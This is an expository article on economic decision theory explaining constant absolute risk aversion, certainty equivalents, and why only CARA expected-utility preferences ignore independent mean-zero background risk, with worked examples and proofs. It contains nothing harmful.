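# Risk-Averse Preferences That Ignore Mean-Zero Background Risk, and Constant Absolute Risk Aversion

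## Gambles, certainty equivalents and constant absolute risk aversion

In economics, background risk is risk that a person bears whatever she chooses. Someone deciding whether to insure a car or buy shares, for example, may also have an income that could fall and a house that could lose value. An analysis of that decision can leave these risks out if they would not change her choice. Whether they would depends on her attitude to risk as well as on the risks themselves. The simplest case is a background risk that is statistically independent of the options, meaning that its outcome carries no information about theirs, and that has a mean of zero, so that on average it makes her neither richer nor poorer.

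One long-established family of preferences, constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), ignores independent risks altogether. Explaining why requires a few standard tools.

### What a gamble is worth

A gamble is a random amount of money added to what the decision maker already has. Unless the text says otherwise, gambles are bounded, meaning there is a limit to how much she can win or lose on each. The running example is a fair coin toss that pays $120 on heads and costs $100 on tails, so its mean is $10.

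A cautious person may still refuse the coin toss. Expected utility theory became a prominent tool of economic analysis in the 1940s through the work of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (Meyer and Meyer, 2006, *Measuring Risk Aversion*). It describes such a person with a utility function u that gives each level of wealth a number. She averages the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and picks the option with the highest average. Suppose she has $1,000 and her utility is the natural logarithm of her wealth. The coin toss would leave her with $1,120 or $900, and the average of ln 1,120 and ln 900 is ln 1,003.99. She therefore finds the gamble just as good as receiving $3.99 for certain.

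That sure amount is the gamble's certainty equivalent. For a gamble X and wealth w, it is the number c that solves u(w + c) = E[u(w + X)], where E denotes expected value. The risk premium is the gamble's mean minus its certainty equivalent, here $6.01. It is the amount she would give up, on average, to avoid the uncertainty. Because she always prefers more money to less, ranking gambles by certainty equivalent gives the same order as ranking them by expected utility, and certainty equivalents are in dollars.

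A risk-averse decision maker never values a gamble above its mean. Under expected utility, this is equivalent to u being concave. The curve never gets steeper as wealth grows, so losing $100 lowers utility by at least as much as gaining $100 raises it. A decision maker with a linear u is risk-neutral, so the certainty equivalent equals the mean, and one with a convex u is risk-seeking.

### Measuring risk aversion

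The link between risk aversion and concave utility goes back to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738, but a good measure of its strength arrived only in the 1960s, as the economist Kimball notes in a paper on precautionary saving. The second derivative u'' looks like the obvious candidate, because it registers how sharply the curve bends. The trouble is that utility has no natural unit. Doubling every utility number leaves all choices as they were and doubles u''. Dividing by the slope u' cancels the unit, and the result is the coefficient of absolute risk aversion:

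−u''(x)/u'(x)

John Pratt introduced this measure of risk aversion in a 1964 article, reissued as Pratt (1992), *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*. Kenneth Arrow arrived at the same measure in lectures published in Helsinki in 1965, and economists now call it the Arrow-Pratt coefficient.

The "small" in Pratt's title refers to an approximation. Take a small risk Z with mean zero and variance σ², held at wealth x, and let π be its risk premium, so that u(x − π) = E[u(x + Z)]. The left side is close to u(x) − πu'(x). The right side is close to u(x) + ½σ²u''(x), since the term in u' drops out when Z averages zero. Equating the two gives

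π ≈ ½σ² × (−u''(x)/u'(x)).

The premium for a small risk is thus half the variance times the coefficient. The "large" refers to a theorem about gambles of any size. One person demands at least as large a premium as another for every gamble at every level of wealth if and only if her coefficient is at least as high at every level of wealth.

For logarithmic utility the coefficient is 1/x, which falls as wealth rises. The decision maker who valued the coin toss at $3.99 when she had $1,000 would value it at $9.40 if she had $10,000. This pattern is called decreasing absolute risk aversion, and Meyer and Meyer report that economists now widely accept it as a description of attitudes to wealth. It is evidence against the view that CARA literally describes most people, even if CARA is useful as a tool.

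### Constant absolute risk aversion

A CARA decision maker has the same coefficient, r, at every level of wealth. If −u''/u' equals r everywhere, the logarithm of u' is linear with slope −r, so u' is proportional to exp(−rx). Integrating shows that, apart from the choice of unit and zero point, u(x) is −exp(−rx) when r is positive, x when r is zero, and exp(−rx) when r is negative, in which case she seeks risk.

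To find the certainty equivalent, set the utility of a sure amount c equal to the expected utility of the gamble, −exp(−rc) = −E[exp(−rX)], and solve for c:

C_r(X) = −(1/r) ln E[exp(−rX)]

For the coin toss with r = 0.001, exp(−0.12) is 0.8869 and exp(0.1) is 1.1052. Their average is 0.99605, whose natural logarithm is −0.00396, and dividing by −0.001 gives a certainty equivalent of $3.96. The risk premium is $6.04. Pratt's approximation, half the variance of 12,100 times 0.001, gives $6.05. The approximation is exact for a gamble with a normal distribution (which is not bounded), so the certainty equivalent is then the mean minus ½r times the variance. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Attitudes Towards Risk* give this formula as one reason CARA is convenient.

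The coin toss has quite different values for people with different coefficients:

| r (per dollar) | Certainty equivalent of the coin toss |
|---|---|
| 0 | $10.00 |
| 0.0001 | $9.40 |
| 0.001 | $3.96 |
| 0.01 | −$41.19 |
| 0.1 | −$93.07 |
| 1 | −$99.31 |

A negative entry means that she would pay to avoid the gamble, as she would when r exceeds about 0.00166. As r approaches zero, C_r approaches the mean, because exp(−rX) is then close to 1 − rX and the formula reduces to E[X]. As r grows without limit, C_r approaches the worst outcome. The loss of $100 contributes ½exp(100r) to the expectation, which soon far exceeds the contribution of the win, so C_r is close to −100 + (ln 2)/r. With r = 1 that is already −$99.31. So C_0 denotes the mean and C_∞ the worst outcome, or more exactly the highest amount that the gamble is certain not to fall below. As r goes to minus infinity, C_r approaches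 the best outcome, $120.

Much of the theory beyond expected utility comes from *Monotone Additive Statistics* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2024), which studies rules that summarise a gamble in a single number. Its first circulated version (2021) writes the certainty equivalent C_r as K_a(X) = (1/a) ln E[exp(aX)], where a = −r. Risk aversion therefore corresponds to negative a, and C_0.001 is K_−0.001 in that notation.

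Under CARA, a sure change in wealth has no effect on attitudes to gambles. Adding w dollars to every outcome multiplies E[exp(−rX)] by exp(−rw), so taking the logarithm and dividing by −r raises the certainty equivalent by exactly w. The coin toss is worth $3.96 to a CARA decision maker with r = 0.001 whether she has $1,000 or $1 million. MIT OpenCourseWare shows that if she can split her money between a safe and a risky asset, she puts the same dollar amount into the risky one regardless of her wealth.

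It also means that the lowest price at which a CARA decision maker would sell a gamble equals the highest price she would pay for it. These prices can differ for other people. The logarithmic decision maker with $1,000 would accept no less than $3.99 in place of the coin toss but would pay at most $3.97 to acquire it, because paying makes her slightly poorer and hence slightly more cautious.

### Ranking gambles without knowing the utility function

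Some gambles are better than others for everyone, or for everyone who dislikes risk. X first-order stochastically dominates Y when X is at least as likely as Y to exceed every threshold. For example, a second bet on the same coin that loses $90 on heads and wins $130 on tails dominates the original coin toss, even though it does much worse when the coin lands heads. Dominance depends only on the probabilities of the payoffs, and an even chance of −$90 or $130 is at least as likely to exceed any threshold as an even chance of −$100 or $120.

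X first-order dominates Y exactly when every decision maker with a weakly increasing utility function likes X at least as much as Y. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Stochastic Dominance* proves both directions. If X dominates, one can build it from Y by replacing outcomes with others at least as good, so no such decision maker likes X less than Y. If X does not dominate, Y is more likely than X to exceed some threshold, and a person who cares only about exceeding that threshold prefers Y.

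Second-order stochastic dominance requires agreement only among decision makers with increasing concave utility. X dominates Y if all of them like X at least as much as Y. Ten dollars for certain dominates the coin toss in the second-order sense but not in the first-order sense, because only the coin toss can pay more than $10.

When two gambles X and Y have the same mean, X second-order dominates Y exactly when Y is a mean-preserving spread of X. This means that Y has the same distribution as X plus noise that averages zero whatever the outcome of X. Suppose that the coin toss still pays $120 on heads, but that on tails a second coin decides whether the loss is $50 or $150. The mean is still $10, and the new gamble is a spread of the old one. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, proved that adding noise of this kind is equivalent to shifting probability from the centre of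 a distribution to its tails, and to making a gamble less attractive to every risk-averse expected-utility maximiser. Noise makes the gamble less attractive because, at each outcome of X, a person with concave utility prefers the outcome itself to the outcome plus noise. She therefore prefers X to Y overall.

Variance, the traditional measure of risk, does not fit this definition. Consider two gambles with mean zero. The first loses $90 with probability 0.1 and otherwise wins $10, and the second wins or loses $40 on a fair coin. The first has the lower variance, 900 against 1,600, and a CARA decision maker with r = 0.001 prefers it, with certainty equivalents of −$0.46 and −$0.80. With r = 0.05, the possible loss of $90 weighs far more heavily and the preference reverses, with certainty equivalents of −$45.13 and −$26.50. Neither gamble is a spread of the other, and risk-averse people can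 reasonably disagree about which is riskier. Rothschild and Stiglitz stress that their ordering is only partial for this reason.

### Why an independent risk drops out

Adding an independent background risk with mean zero produces a mean-preserving spread. Every risk-averse expected-utility maximiser is therefore at least as happy without the risk, and a strictly risk-averse one is happier. She can still ignore the risk in the sense that it changes neither how she compares the gambles on offer nor the sure amount she would accept in place of one of them.

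Under CARA both do stay the same, and the reason fits on one line. When X and Z are independent, the expectation of a product is the product of the expectations, so

E[exp(−r(X + Z))] = E[exp(−rX)] × E[exp(−rZ)].

Taking logarithms and dividing by −r turns the product into a sum:

C_r(X + Z) = C_r(X) + C_r(Z)

The background risk adds the same amount, C_r(Z), to every option's certainty equivalent, so it cancels from any comparison between options. The argument doesn't require Z to have mean zero, so under CARA no independent background risk, favourable or not, changes how options are ranked.

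Suppose that the decision maker with r = 0.001 also stands to win or lose $1,000 on a second fair coin. The certainty equivalent of this background risk alone is −$433.78. With the original coin toss added, her total gain or loss is $1,120, $900, −$880 or −$1,100, each with probability one quarter, and the certainty equivalent from the formula is −$429.82. If she took a sure amount s instead of the original coin toss, she would hold the background risk plus s, with a certainty equivalent of −$433.78 + s. She is therefore indifferent between the two when s is $3.96, which is also the certainty equivalent of the original coin toss when she faces no other risk.

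This result depends on the two bets being independent. If a single coin settled both, so that she won $1,000 exactly when she won $120, adding the coin toss would lower her certainty equivalent by $76.18. If the two bets always went opposite ways, the coin toss would partly insure her and raise her certainty equivalent by $91.09.

The mean is the special case r = 0, and it is also additive over independent gambles. *Monotone additive statistics* notes that, among expected-utility maximisers, only those with CARA preferences are unaffected by independent background risk. Other preferences outside expected utility share this property, because an average of C_r over several values of r is also additive.

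## What it means for background risk not to matter

CARA decision makers ignore independent background risk in every sense. Others may ignore it in one sense but not another, so the condition must be precise. Assume that the decision maker can rank any two gambles, that her rankings are consistent, and that she cares only about the possible payoffs and their probabilities. Assume also that an extra sure dollar makes her better off whatever gamble she holds.

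### Sure changes and risky changes

An agent's preferences are wealth invariant if she prefers gamble X to gamble Y exactly when she prefers X + w to Y + w, for every sure amount w. An inheritance or a fine then never changes her choice between gambles.

A person's preferences are risk invariant if she prefers X to Y exactly when she prefers X + Z to Y + Z, for every Z that has mean zero and is independent of both X and Y. Adding such a Z introduces uncertainty without changing the mean of either option.

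Together, the two conditions are equivalent to invariance to every independent risk, whatever its mean. A background risk Z with mean m is a sure change of m plus a mean-zero risk, Z − m. Someone who satisfies both conditions can ignore the mean-zero risk by risk invariance and the sure change by wealth invariance. Conversely, sure amounts and mean-zero background risks are both independent risks, so someone who ignores all independent risks satisfies both conditions.

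### Rankings and valuations

A background risk can change what a gamble is worth to someone without changing a particular choice. The decision maker with logarithmic utility and $1,000 values the coin toss (win $120 or lose $100) at $3.99. If she also stands to win or lose $300 on a second, independent toss, she still accepts the first but values it at only $2.81. If the second toss is for $600, the value of the first drops to −$2.80 and she refuses it.

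These figures are conditional valuations. The conditional valuation of X given Z is the sure amount c that makes her indifferent between X + Z and c + Z. She bears the background risk Z either way, so c measures what X is worth to her as an addition to Z. Only one amount can do this, because raising c always makes c + Z better. When Z is zero, c is the ordinary certainty equivalent, C(X).

Background risk can change a gamble's conditional valuation and still leave some rankings unchanged, but not all of them. Risk invariance holds exactly when every gamble has the same conditional valuation under every independent mean-zero Z as it has with no background risk.

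Suppose first that risk invariance holds. She is indifferent between X and the sure amount C(X). A sure amount is independent of everything, so the condition applies to this pair. She is therefore also indifferent between X + Z and C(X) + Z, which means that the conditional valuation of X given Z is C(X).

Suppose instead that conditional valuations never change. Then X + Z is as good as C(X) + Z, and Y + Z is as good as C(Y) + Z. Because more sure money is always better, she prefers X + Z to Y + Z exactly when C(X) is larger than C(Y), which is exactly when she prefers X to Y.

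Bearing the background risk can still lower the total certainty equivalent of her position, as the $1,000 bet did by $433.78 for the CARA decision maker with r = 0.001. What stays the same is the difference that X makes. Under wealth invariance, C(c + Z) is c + C(Z), since a sure amount shifts the value of any gamble by exactly that amount. Adding risk invariance gives

C(X + Z) = C(X) + C(Z)

for every independent Z. So additivity, the property that made background risk drop out under CARA, follows from the two invariance conditions together. Risk invariance alone gives only C(X + Z) = C(C(X) + Z), and the right-hand side need not split into a sum.

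### Each condition without the other

Wealth invariance and risk invariance are easy to confuse under expected utility, because wealth invariance implies CARA, and CARA implies risk invariance. Skiadas (2016), in *Scale or Translation Invariant Additive Preferences*, proves the first implication for all increasing, continuous preferences with an additive representation, which include expected utility preferences. Separating the two conditions requires looking at other ways of ranking gambles.

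Consider someone who ranks gambles by their medians. Adding $50 to every payoff adds $50 to the median, so she satisfies wealth invariance. Let X pay $1 with probability 0.6 and lose $10 with probability 0.4. Its median is $1, so she prefers it to nothing. Let Z be an independent background risk that pays $2 with probability 0.6 and loses $3 with probability 0.4, which has mean zero and median $2. The sum X + Z has four possible values:

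| Total payoff | Probability | Probability of this or less |
|---|---|---|
| −$13 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| −$8 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| −$2 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| $3 | 0.36 | 1.00 |

The median of the sum is −$2, compared with $2 if she bears Z alone. She now refuses X, and its conditional valuation has fallen from $1 to −$4. This happens because the median depends only on which payoff lies in the middle. X and Z are each more likely than not to turn out well, but the chance that both do is only 0.36.

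The opposite case is a ranking by the number

(E[X])³ + C_r(X),

with payoffs in dollars. A mean-zero Z leaves the first term as it was and adds C_r(Z) to the second. It adds the same amount for every gamble, so risk invariance holds. The cube makes wealth invariance fail. With r = 0.001 the coin toss scores 1,000 + 3.96, or 1,003.96, and a sure $9 scores 729 + 9, or 738, so she prefers the coin toss. Now take $10 from her in either case. The coin toss becomes an even chance of winning or losing $110, which scores −6.04, and the sure $9 becomes a sure loss of $1, which scores −2. She now prefers the sure amount. (Other increasing functions of the mean would serve in place of the cube.)

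This ranking also shows why additivity needs both conditions. The coin toss has a certainty equivalent of $9.98. The $1,000 background risk has a certainty equivalent of −$7.53, because the cube gives even a sure loss of a few dollars a very low score. Together they have a certainty equivalent of $8.25, not the $2.45 that adding the two would give. Yet the conditional valuation of the coin toss given the background risk is still $9.98.

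Requiring Z to have mean zero therefore separates the effect of uncertainty from the effect of being richer or poorer on average. The decision maker with the cubic ranking ignores any independent risk that averages zero, but one that averages −$10 reverses her choice between the coin toss and the sure $9. A person could reasonably take fewer risks after becoming poorer yet see no reason to do so merely because her wealth is uncertain. Risk invariance permits this combination, which invariance to every independent risk would rule out.

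Her choice can also depend on whether she first learns the outcome of the background risk. Suppose the background risk is an equal chance of winning or losing $10. While the outcome is unknown, the decision maker with the cubic ranking prefers the coin toss to the sure $9, as before. If she first learns that she has lost the $10, she prefers the sure $9. A risk resolved before the choice is a change in wealth, and risk invariance does not restrict how she responds to it. Information about a background risk can therefore be valuable to someone even if the risk would never affect her choices while unresolved.

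*A Contextual Uncertainty Condition for Behavior Under Risk* studies the value of such information under expected utility. A person faces two independent uncertainties about her wealth, one more spread out than the other, and can resolve one of them before choosing between financial prospects. Intuitively, resolving the larger one should help more. The only increasing, risk-averse utility functions with this property are those of the form aw − b exp(−cw), where w is wealth and a, b and c are not negative. If a is zero, the function is CARA and resolving either uncertainty is worthless, since she would make the same choice whatever she learned.

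### Why the background risk has to be independent

Without independence, almost nobody could satisfy the condition. Compare the coin toss with its mean, a sure $10. Let Z be a bet that loses $110 if the same coin lands heads and wins $110 if it lands tails. Z has mean zero, but the coin toss plus Z is $10 for certain, and the sure $10 plus Z is an even chance of −$100 or $120, the same probabilities as the original coin toss. Adding Z therefore swaps the two options, so anyone who strictly prefers one of them must reverse her choice and would be wrong to ignore this background risk.

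The same construction works for any gamble X with mean m. A risk-averse person likes m at least as much as X. If she ignored all mean-zero risks, including those that depend on X, adding m − X to both options would not change her ranking, so she would like 2m − X at least as much as m. But 2m − X also has mean m, so risk aversion makes her like m at least as much as 2m − X. She must therefore be indifferent between the two, and hence also between m and X. So a risk-averse person can ignore every mean-zero risk only if she is risk-neutral.

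When the risks have a joint normal distribution, one can calculate exactly how much a departure from independence matters to a CARA decision maker. Let X have mean μ and variance σ², and let Z have mean zero and variance τ². The variance of X + Z is σ² + τ² + 2Cov(X, Z), where the covariance is the correlation times the two standard deviations. Since the certainty equivalent of a normal gamble is its mean minus ½r times its variance, the conditional valuation c solves

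μ − ½r(σ² + τ² + 2Cov(X, Z)) = c − ½rτ².

The background variance τ² cancels, which leaves

c = μ − ½rσ² − r Cov(X, Z).

The first two terms together are the value of X on its own. The last term lowers the total if X adds to a risk she already bears and raises it if X offsets that risk.

The covariance term can easily outweigh the others. Suppose X has the same mean and standard deviation as the coin toss, $10 and $110, Z has a standard deviation of $1,000, and r is 0.001. With no correlation, X is worth $3.95. A correlation of 0.1 lowers its value to −$7.05, and a correlation of −0.1 raises it to $14.95. She refuses X at any correlation above about 0.036. Taking only a tenth of X does not solve the problem, because the ordinary risk premium falls to a hundredth but the covariance term falls only to a tenth, as the mean does.

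A person who ignores background risk can rank gambles correctly even when she values them incorrectly. If two gambles have the same covariance with Z, the charge is the same for both and cancels when she compares them. An employee choosing between two funds that both tend to fall when her industry does badly might rank them correctly without considering her salary, but she would still overvalue both relative to cash.

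Zero correlation can replace independence in this calculation only because the two are equivalent for jointly normal risks. Other risks can be uncorrelated without being independent. Suppose that when the coin lands tails, a second coin decides whether the decision maker wins or loses $1,000, and that when it lands heads she has no background risk. The background risk averages zero on both heads and tails, so it is uncorrelated with the coin toss. But she faces it only when the coin toss would lose her $100, and a loss hurts her more when she may also lose $1,000. With r = 0.001, this background risk lowers the value of the coin toss from $3.96 to −$19.16.

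### Shifting and scaling

Economists also use the phrase "constant risk aversion" for a property that has little to do with background risk. Safra and Segal (1998), in *Constant risk aversion*, define it to mean that a preference between two gambles does not change when the same constant is added to all their payoffs, or when all their payoffs are multiplied by the same positive number. The first condition is wealth invariance. The second is scale invariance, which means, for example, that the preference stays the same when the stakes change from dollars to thousands of dollars.

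CARA fails the second half unless the decision maker is risk-neutral. If a gamble is multiplied by t, its certainty equivalent is t times what it would be for the original gamble with her coefficient multiplied by t, C_r(tX) = tC_{tr}(X), so she acts as if she were more risk-averse when the stakes are larger. With r = 0.001, for example, she prefers a 10% chance of losing $90 (and otherwise winning $10) to a fair coin toss to win or lose $40. At fifty times the stakes, she chooses as someone with r = 0.05 would at the original stakes, and she prefers the coin toss. CARA therefore satisfies risk invariance but not Safra and Segal's condition.

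The converse also fails. The median moves in step with any shift or change of scale, and it violates risk invariance. A risk-averse example comes from Safra and Segal (2006), in *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories*. It is a special case of the economist Faruk Gul's theory of disappointment aversion, in which people give extra weight to outcomes that fall short of the gamble's certainty equivalent. Here a dollar of shortfall counts twice as much as a dollar of excess, so the certainty equivalent v solves

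E[max(v − X, 0)] = ½E[max(X − v, 0)].

Alone, the coin toss is worth −$26.67 to this person. With an independent, mean-zero background risk of winning or losing $1,000, its conditional valuation is $10, its full mean, because the background risk alone has a certainty equivalent of −$333.33 and the two together have one of −$323.33. Whether she ends up above or below the combined certainty equivalent depends only on the $1,000 bet. Within either outcome of that bet, each dollar won or lost on the coin toss has the same weight, so she treats the toss as a risk-neutral person would and accepts it, although she would refuse it without the background risk.

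Quiggin (2003), in *Background risk in generalized expected utility theory*, showed that the same effect occurs for a wide range of risk-averse preferences outside expected utility. Under these preferences, independent risks are complementary, meaning that bearing one makes another more attractive.

Background risk can even destroy scale invariance. A coin toss ten times as large pays $1,200 or costs $1,000. On its own, it is worth −$266.67, ten times the value of the original toss. Beside the same $1,000 background risk, it is worth only $13.33, not ten times the earlier $10, because it is large enough to affect whether she ends up above or below her certainty equivalent. Tsanakas found that adding background risk makes distortion measures, which value a position by reweighting the probabilities of its outcomes, similarly sensitive to scale.

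| Ranking of gambles by | Wealth invariance | Risk invariance | Invariance to scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C_r, with r not zero | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cube of the mean plus C_r, with r not zero | No | Yes | No |
| Median | Yes | No | Yes |
| Safra and Segal's disappointment-averse example | Yes | No | Yes |

### Combining the risks or valuing them separately

Under risk invariance, the decision maker treats X + Z as a single gamble and first works out the probability of each total payoff. *Risk Taking with Background Risk under Recursive Rank-Dependent Utility* (Freeman, 2017) analyses a decision maker who instead values the two risks in stages, treating the background risk as resolving after the gamble on offer. For each outcome of the gamble, she replaces the remaining background risk with its certainty equivalent, then values the gamble over the resulting sure amounts.

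The difference matters for anyone who satisfies wealth invariance but not risk invariance. In the staged calculation, an outcome y followed by the background risk is worth y + C(Z). The background risk therefore shifts every outcome of the gamble by the same sure amount, and wealth invariance is enough to ensure that this doesn't change the gamble's value. The disappointment-averse person would value the coin toss at −$26.67 with or without the $1,000 bet.

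Freeman studies rank-dependent utility, in which people order outcomes from worst to best and weight them partly by rank. If utility is linear in money, background risk again leaves the value of a gamble unchanged under the staged calculation. If the same person instead combines the risks into one gamble, Quiggin's result applies, and an unfavourable background risk makes her less averse to other risks. Two people with the same attitude to every gamble taken alone can therefore respond differently to background risk if only one of them combines it with the gamble being considered.

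## Testing a utility function under expected utility

For an expected-utility maximiser, bearing a background risk has the same effect on choice as having a different utility function. Suppose her utility function is u and she bears a background risk Z. If her wealth apart from Z is x, her expected utility is

v_Z(x) = E[u(x + Z)].

Economists call v_Z her derived utility function, as in *Locally Greater Vulnerability to Background Risk*. Suppose the rest of her wealth is a gamble X, independent of Z. Averaging over Z first and then over X gives E[u(X + Z)] = E[v_Z(X)]. She therefore ranks such gambles as someone with utility v_Z and no background risk would.

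### The condition on derived utility

Risk invariance requires u and v_Z to rank all gambles in the same way, for every Z with mean zero. Two utility functions rank all gambles in the same way only if they differ in their unit and zero point alone, so the condition is

v_Z(x) = αu(x) + β, with α positive.

The numbers α and β can depend on Z but not on x.

To see why v_Z must be a positive affine transformation of u, with constants α and β, take three levels of wealth, a < x < b. Some probability p makes her indifferent between having x for certain and having b with probability p and a otherwise, so u(x) = pu(b) + (1 − p)u(a). If v_Z ranks gambles as u does, the same p must satisfy v_Z(x) = pv_Z(b) + (1 − p)v_Z(a). On both scales, the utility of x is then a fraction p of the way from the utility of a to the utility of b. If we choose α and β so that the transformed u equals v_Z at a and b,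 the two are therefore also equal at x.

CARA utility passes the test. If u(x) = −exp(−rx), then v_Z(x) = E[exp(−rZ)]u(x), so α is E[exp(−rZ)] and β is zero. For r = 0.001 and an even chance of winning or losing $1,000, α is 1.543. The background risk therefore makes every expected utility 54% more negative, which leaves their ranking unchanged.

### Which smooth functions could pass

Suppose that u has a continuous second derivative, and let Z be an even chance of winning or losing a small amount h. The terms in u' cancel when one averages u(x + h) and u(x − h), which leaves

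v_Z(x) − u(x) ≈ ½h²u''(x).

The condition requires the left side to equal (α − 1)u(x) + β. Dividing by ½h² gives

u''(x) ≈ [2(α − 1)/h²]u(x) + 2β/h².

The approximation becomes exact as h shrinks to zero. The two coefficients on the right also approach limits, because the equation at any two wealth levels with different utilities determines them. Calling the limits k and l,

u'' = ku + l.

The term ½h²u'' is the change in expected utility from bearing a small risk. This change can vary with wealth, but only as an affine function of utility.

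Differentiating once more gives u''' = ku', so we can reject any utility function for which u'''/u' varies with wealth. Logarithmic utility fails because this ratio is 2/x², which falls as wealth x rises.

The solutions depend on the sign of k. If k is zero, u'' is constant, so u is linear or quadratic. If k is positive, with k = s², then u is A exp(sx) + B exp(−sx) plus a constant. If k is negative, with k = −s², then u is A cos(sx) + B sin(sx) plus a constant.

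*Constant Exchange Risk Properties* derives a similar list from a different generalisation of constant risk aversion. The six forms are linear, exponential and quadratic functions, sums of two exponentials, a linear function plus an exponential, and a linear function times an exponential. Neither the sum nor the product of a linear function and an exponential satisfies u'' = ku + l. The sum, aw − b exp(−cw), is the family that came up earlier in connection with the value of information. A mean-zero background risk Z multiplies its exponential part by E[exp(−cZ)], which exceeds 1, and leaves its linear part unchanged, so the person becomes more risk-averse unless a or b is zero.

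Every solution of u'' = ku + l has a simple derived utility. In the table, Z has mean zero and variance σ², and M(s) = E[exp(sZ)].

| u(x) | v_Z(x) |
|---|---|
| x | x |
| x − bx² | x − bx² − bσ² |
| −exp(−rx) | −M(−r) exp(−rx) |
| A exp(sx) + B exp(−sx) | A M(s) exp(sx) + B M(−s) exp(−sx) |
| sin(sx) | E[cos(sZ)] sin(sx) + E[sin(sZ)] cos(sx) |

If wealth can be any real number, the requirement that more money is always better removes two kinds of function. A quadratic turns at some level of wealth and falls on one side of it. Sines and cosines rise and fall for ever. (They would fail anyway. If Z is an even chance of winning or losing π/s, then E[cos(sZ)] is −1, so the background risk reverses every preference.)

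Monotonicity does not remove every mixture of two exponentials, because A exp(sx) + B exp(−sx) increases everywhere when A is positive and B is negative. For such a mixture to pass, the background risk must multiply both parts by the same factor, which means that M(s) = M(−s). This is true of every symmetric Z. It is false when Z is 2 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3, which also has mean zero. Here

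M(s) − M(−s) = (4/3) sinh(s)(cosh(s) − 1),

which is positive for every positive s. This one skewed risk therefore eliminates all the genuine mixtures, and the only functions left are linear or a single exponential. So a smooth, increasing utility function on the whole line satisfies risk invariance only if it is CARA.

### Quadratic utility

The function u(x) = x − bx², with b positive, fails only because it is not increasing everywhere. Its derived utility is u(x) − bσ², where σ² is the variance of Z, so α is 1 and β is −bσ². This holds for every mean-zero Z, skewed or not, because the expectation of a quadratic depends only on the mean and the variance. The variances of independent risks add, so the background risk lowers the expected utility of every option by the same amount, bσ².

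A change in wealth does alter her choices. Take b = 0.0001, with wealth in dollars, so that utility rises until wealth reaches $5,000. At wealth w, accepting the coin toss (win $120 or lose $100) changes her expected utility by

10 − 0.0001(20w + 12,200) = 8.78 − 0.002w.

She accepts it if she has less than $4,390. She values it at $8.48 if she has $1,000 and at −$2.20 if she has $4,500. Adding a mean-zero background risk changes neither value, as long as the same formula applies to every outcome.

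Her absolute risk aversion is 2b/(1 − 2bx), which rises with wealth and grows without limit as wealth approaches $5,000, whereas economists usually assume that it falls with wealth. Above $5,000 she would prefer less money. Mu and colleagues give an even simpler example, ranking gambles by E[X²], to show that risk invariance can hold without wealth invariance if monotonicity is dropped.

### A function that passes every symmetric test

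The function sinh(sx), which is half of exp(sx) − exp(−sx), is increasing everywhere. It describes someone who is risk-averse when x is negative and risk-seeking when x is positive. If x is her wealth in thousands of dollars relative to some reference level, and s is 1, then at the reference level a fair coin toss to win or lose $1,000 is worth nothing to her, because sinh(1) and sinh(−1) cancel.

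Any symmetric background risk leaves this and all her other valuations unchanged. For example, an independent bet to win or lose $1,000 multiplies her utility function by cosh(1), or 1.543. A researcher who tested her only with fair coin tosses would conclude that she ignores background risk.

If the background risk is instead a 1/3 chance of winning $2,000 and a 2/3 chance of losing $1,000, it multiplies exp(x) by 2.708 but exp(−x) by only 1.857. This increases the weight of the part of her utility function that makes her seek risk relative to the part that makes her avoid it. Her derived utility is a multiple of sinh(x + 0.189), so she chooses as if she were $189 richer and had no background risk. The $1,000 coin toss is then worth $100 to her. If the background risk is a 1/3 chance of losing $2,000 and a 2/3 chance of winning $1,000, the coin toss is worth −$100 to her.

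### A proof that allows kinks and jumps

The derivation so far assumes that u is smooth, which excludes some utility functions that economists use. Suppose that utility is x for gains and 2x for losses, measured from a fixed level of wealth, so that it has a kink at zero. The original coin toss is then as bad as a sure loss of $20. With an independent, fair bet to win or lose $1,000, derived utility has kinks at −$1,000 and $1,000 instead, and between them it is the straight line 1.5x − 500. The coin toss is then worth its mean, $10. This function fails because the added bet changes the value of the coin toss, but ruling out every irregular function takes a different argument.

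Mu and colleagues supply one in an appendix to the 2021 version of their paper. They assume only that u never decreases and is not constant. Their first step is to let Z be an even chance of 1 or −1 and to look only at whole-number levels of wealth, n. The condition on derived utility becomes

½u(n + 1) − αu(n) + ½u(n − 1) = β.

This recurrence takes the place of the differential equation. Given two neighbouring values of u, it determines all the others. Its solutions again fall into three cases.

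If α is 1, each increment u(n + 1) − u(n) equals the previous one plus 2β. If β were not zero, the increments would be negative for low enough n (when β > 0) or for high enough n (when β < 0). But u never decreases, so β must be zero, which rules out a quadratic u. The increments are therefore all equal, and u is linear on the integers.

If α is greater than 1, subtracting a constant from u removes β, and the solutions are combinations of λⁿ, where λ is a root of λ² − 2αλ + 1 = 0. The two roots are positive and multiply to 1, so one can write them as exp(r) and exp(−r), with r positive. Up to a constant, then,

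u(n) = a exp(rn) + b exp(−rn).

Monotonicity requires a to be at least zero and b to be at most zero. To show that they cannot both differ from zero, Mu and colleagues bring in the skewed risk, which is 2 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3. It gives a second recurrence, with its own constant α'. If both exponentials are present, exp(r) and exp(−r) must each be a root of

λ³ − 3α'λ + 2 = 0.

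The three roots of this cubic multiply to −2. If exp(r) and exp(−r) were both roots, the third would be −2, because exp(r) and exp(−r) multiply to 1. The cubic has no λ² term, so its roots add up to zero, and exp(r) + exp(−r) would have to be 2. But that sum is 2α, which is greater than 2, so only one of the exponentials can be present.

If α is less than 1, the roots are complex numbers of modulus 1, and u(n) follows a cosine wave. It either repeats exactly or comes arbitrarily close to repeating. A function that never decreases can do this only if it is constant.

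This determines the form of u on the whole numbers. The same argument, with the background risks scaled down by a factor of k, determines it on the multiples of 1/k for any whole number k. Each of these grids contains the whole numbers, so the formula must be the same on all of them, and together they cover every rational number. Any irrational level of wealth lies between rational levels arbitrarily close to it. Since u never decreases, its value there lies between the formula's values at those rational levels, which converge to the same limit, so the formula holds there too. The proof therefore shows that u is continuous without assuming it.

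The proof uses only two kinds of mean-zero background risk, a fair coin toss and a two-to-one bet, at various scales. An expected-utility maximiser who never prefers less money to more and ignores all of these risks must ignore every independent risk.

### The better-known theorem about wealth

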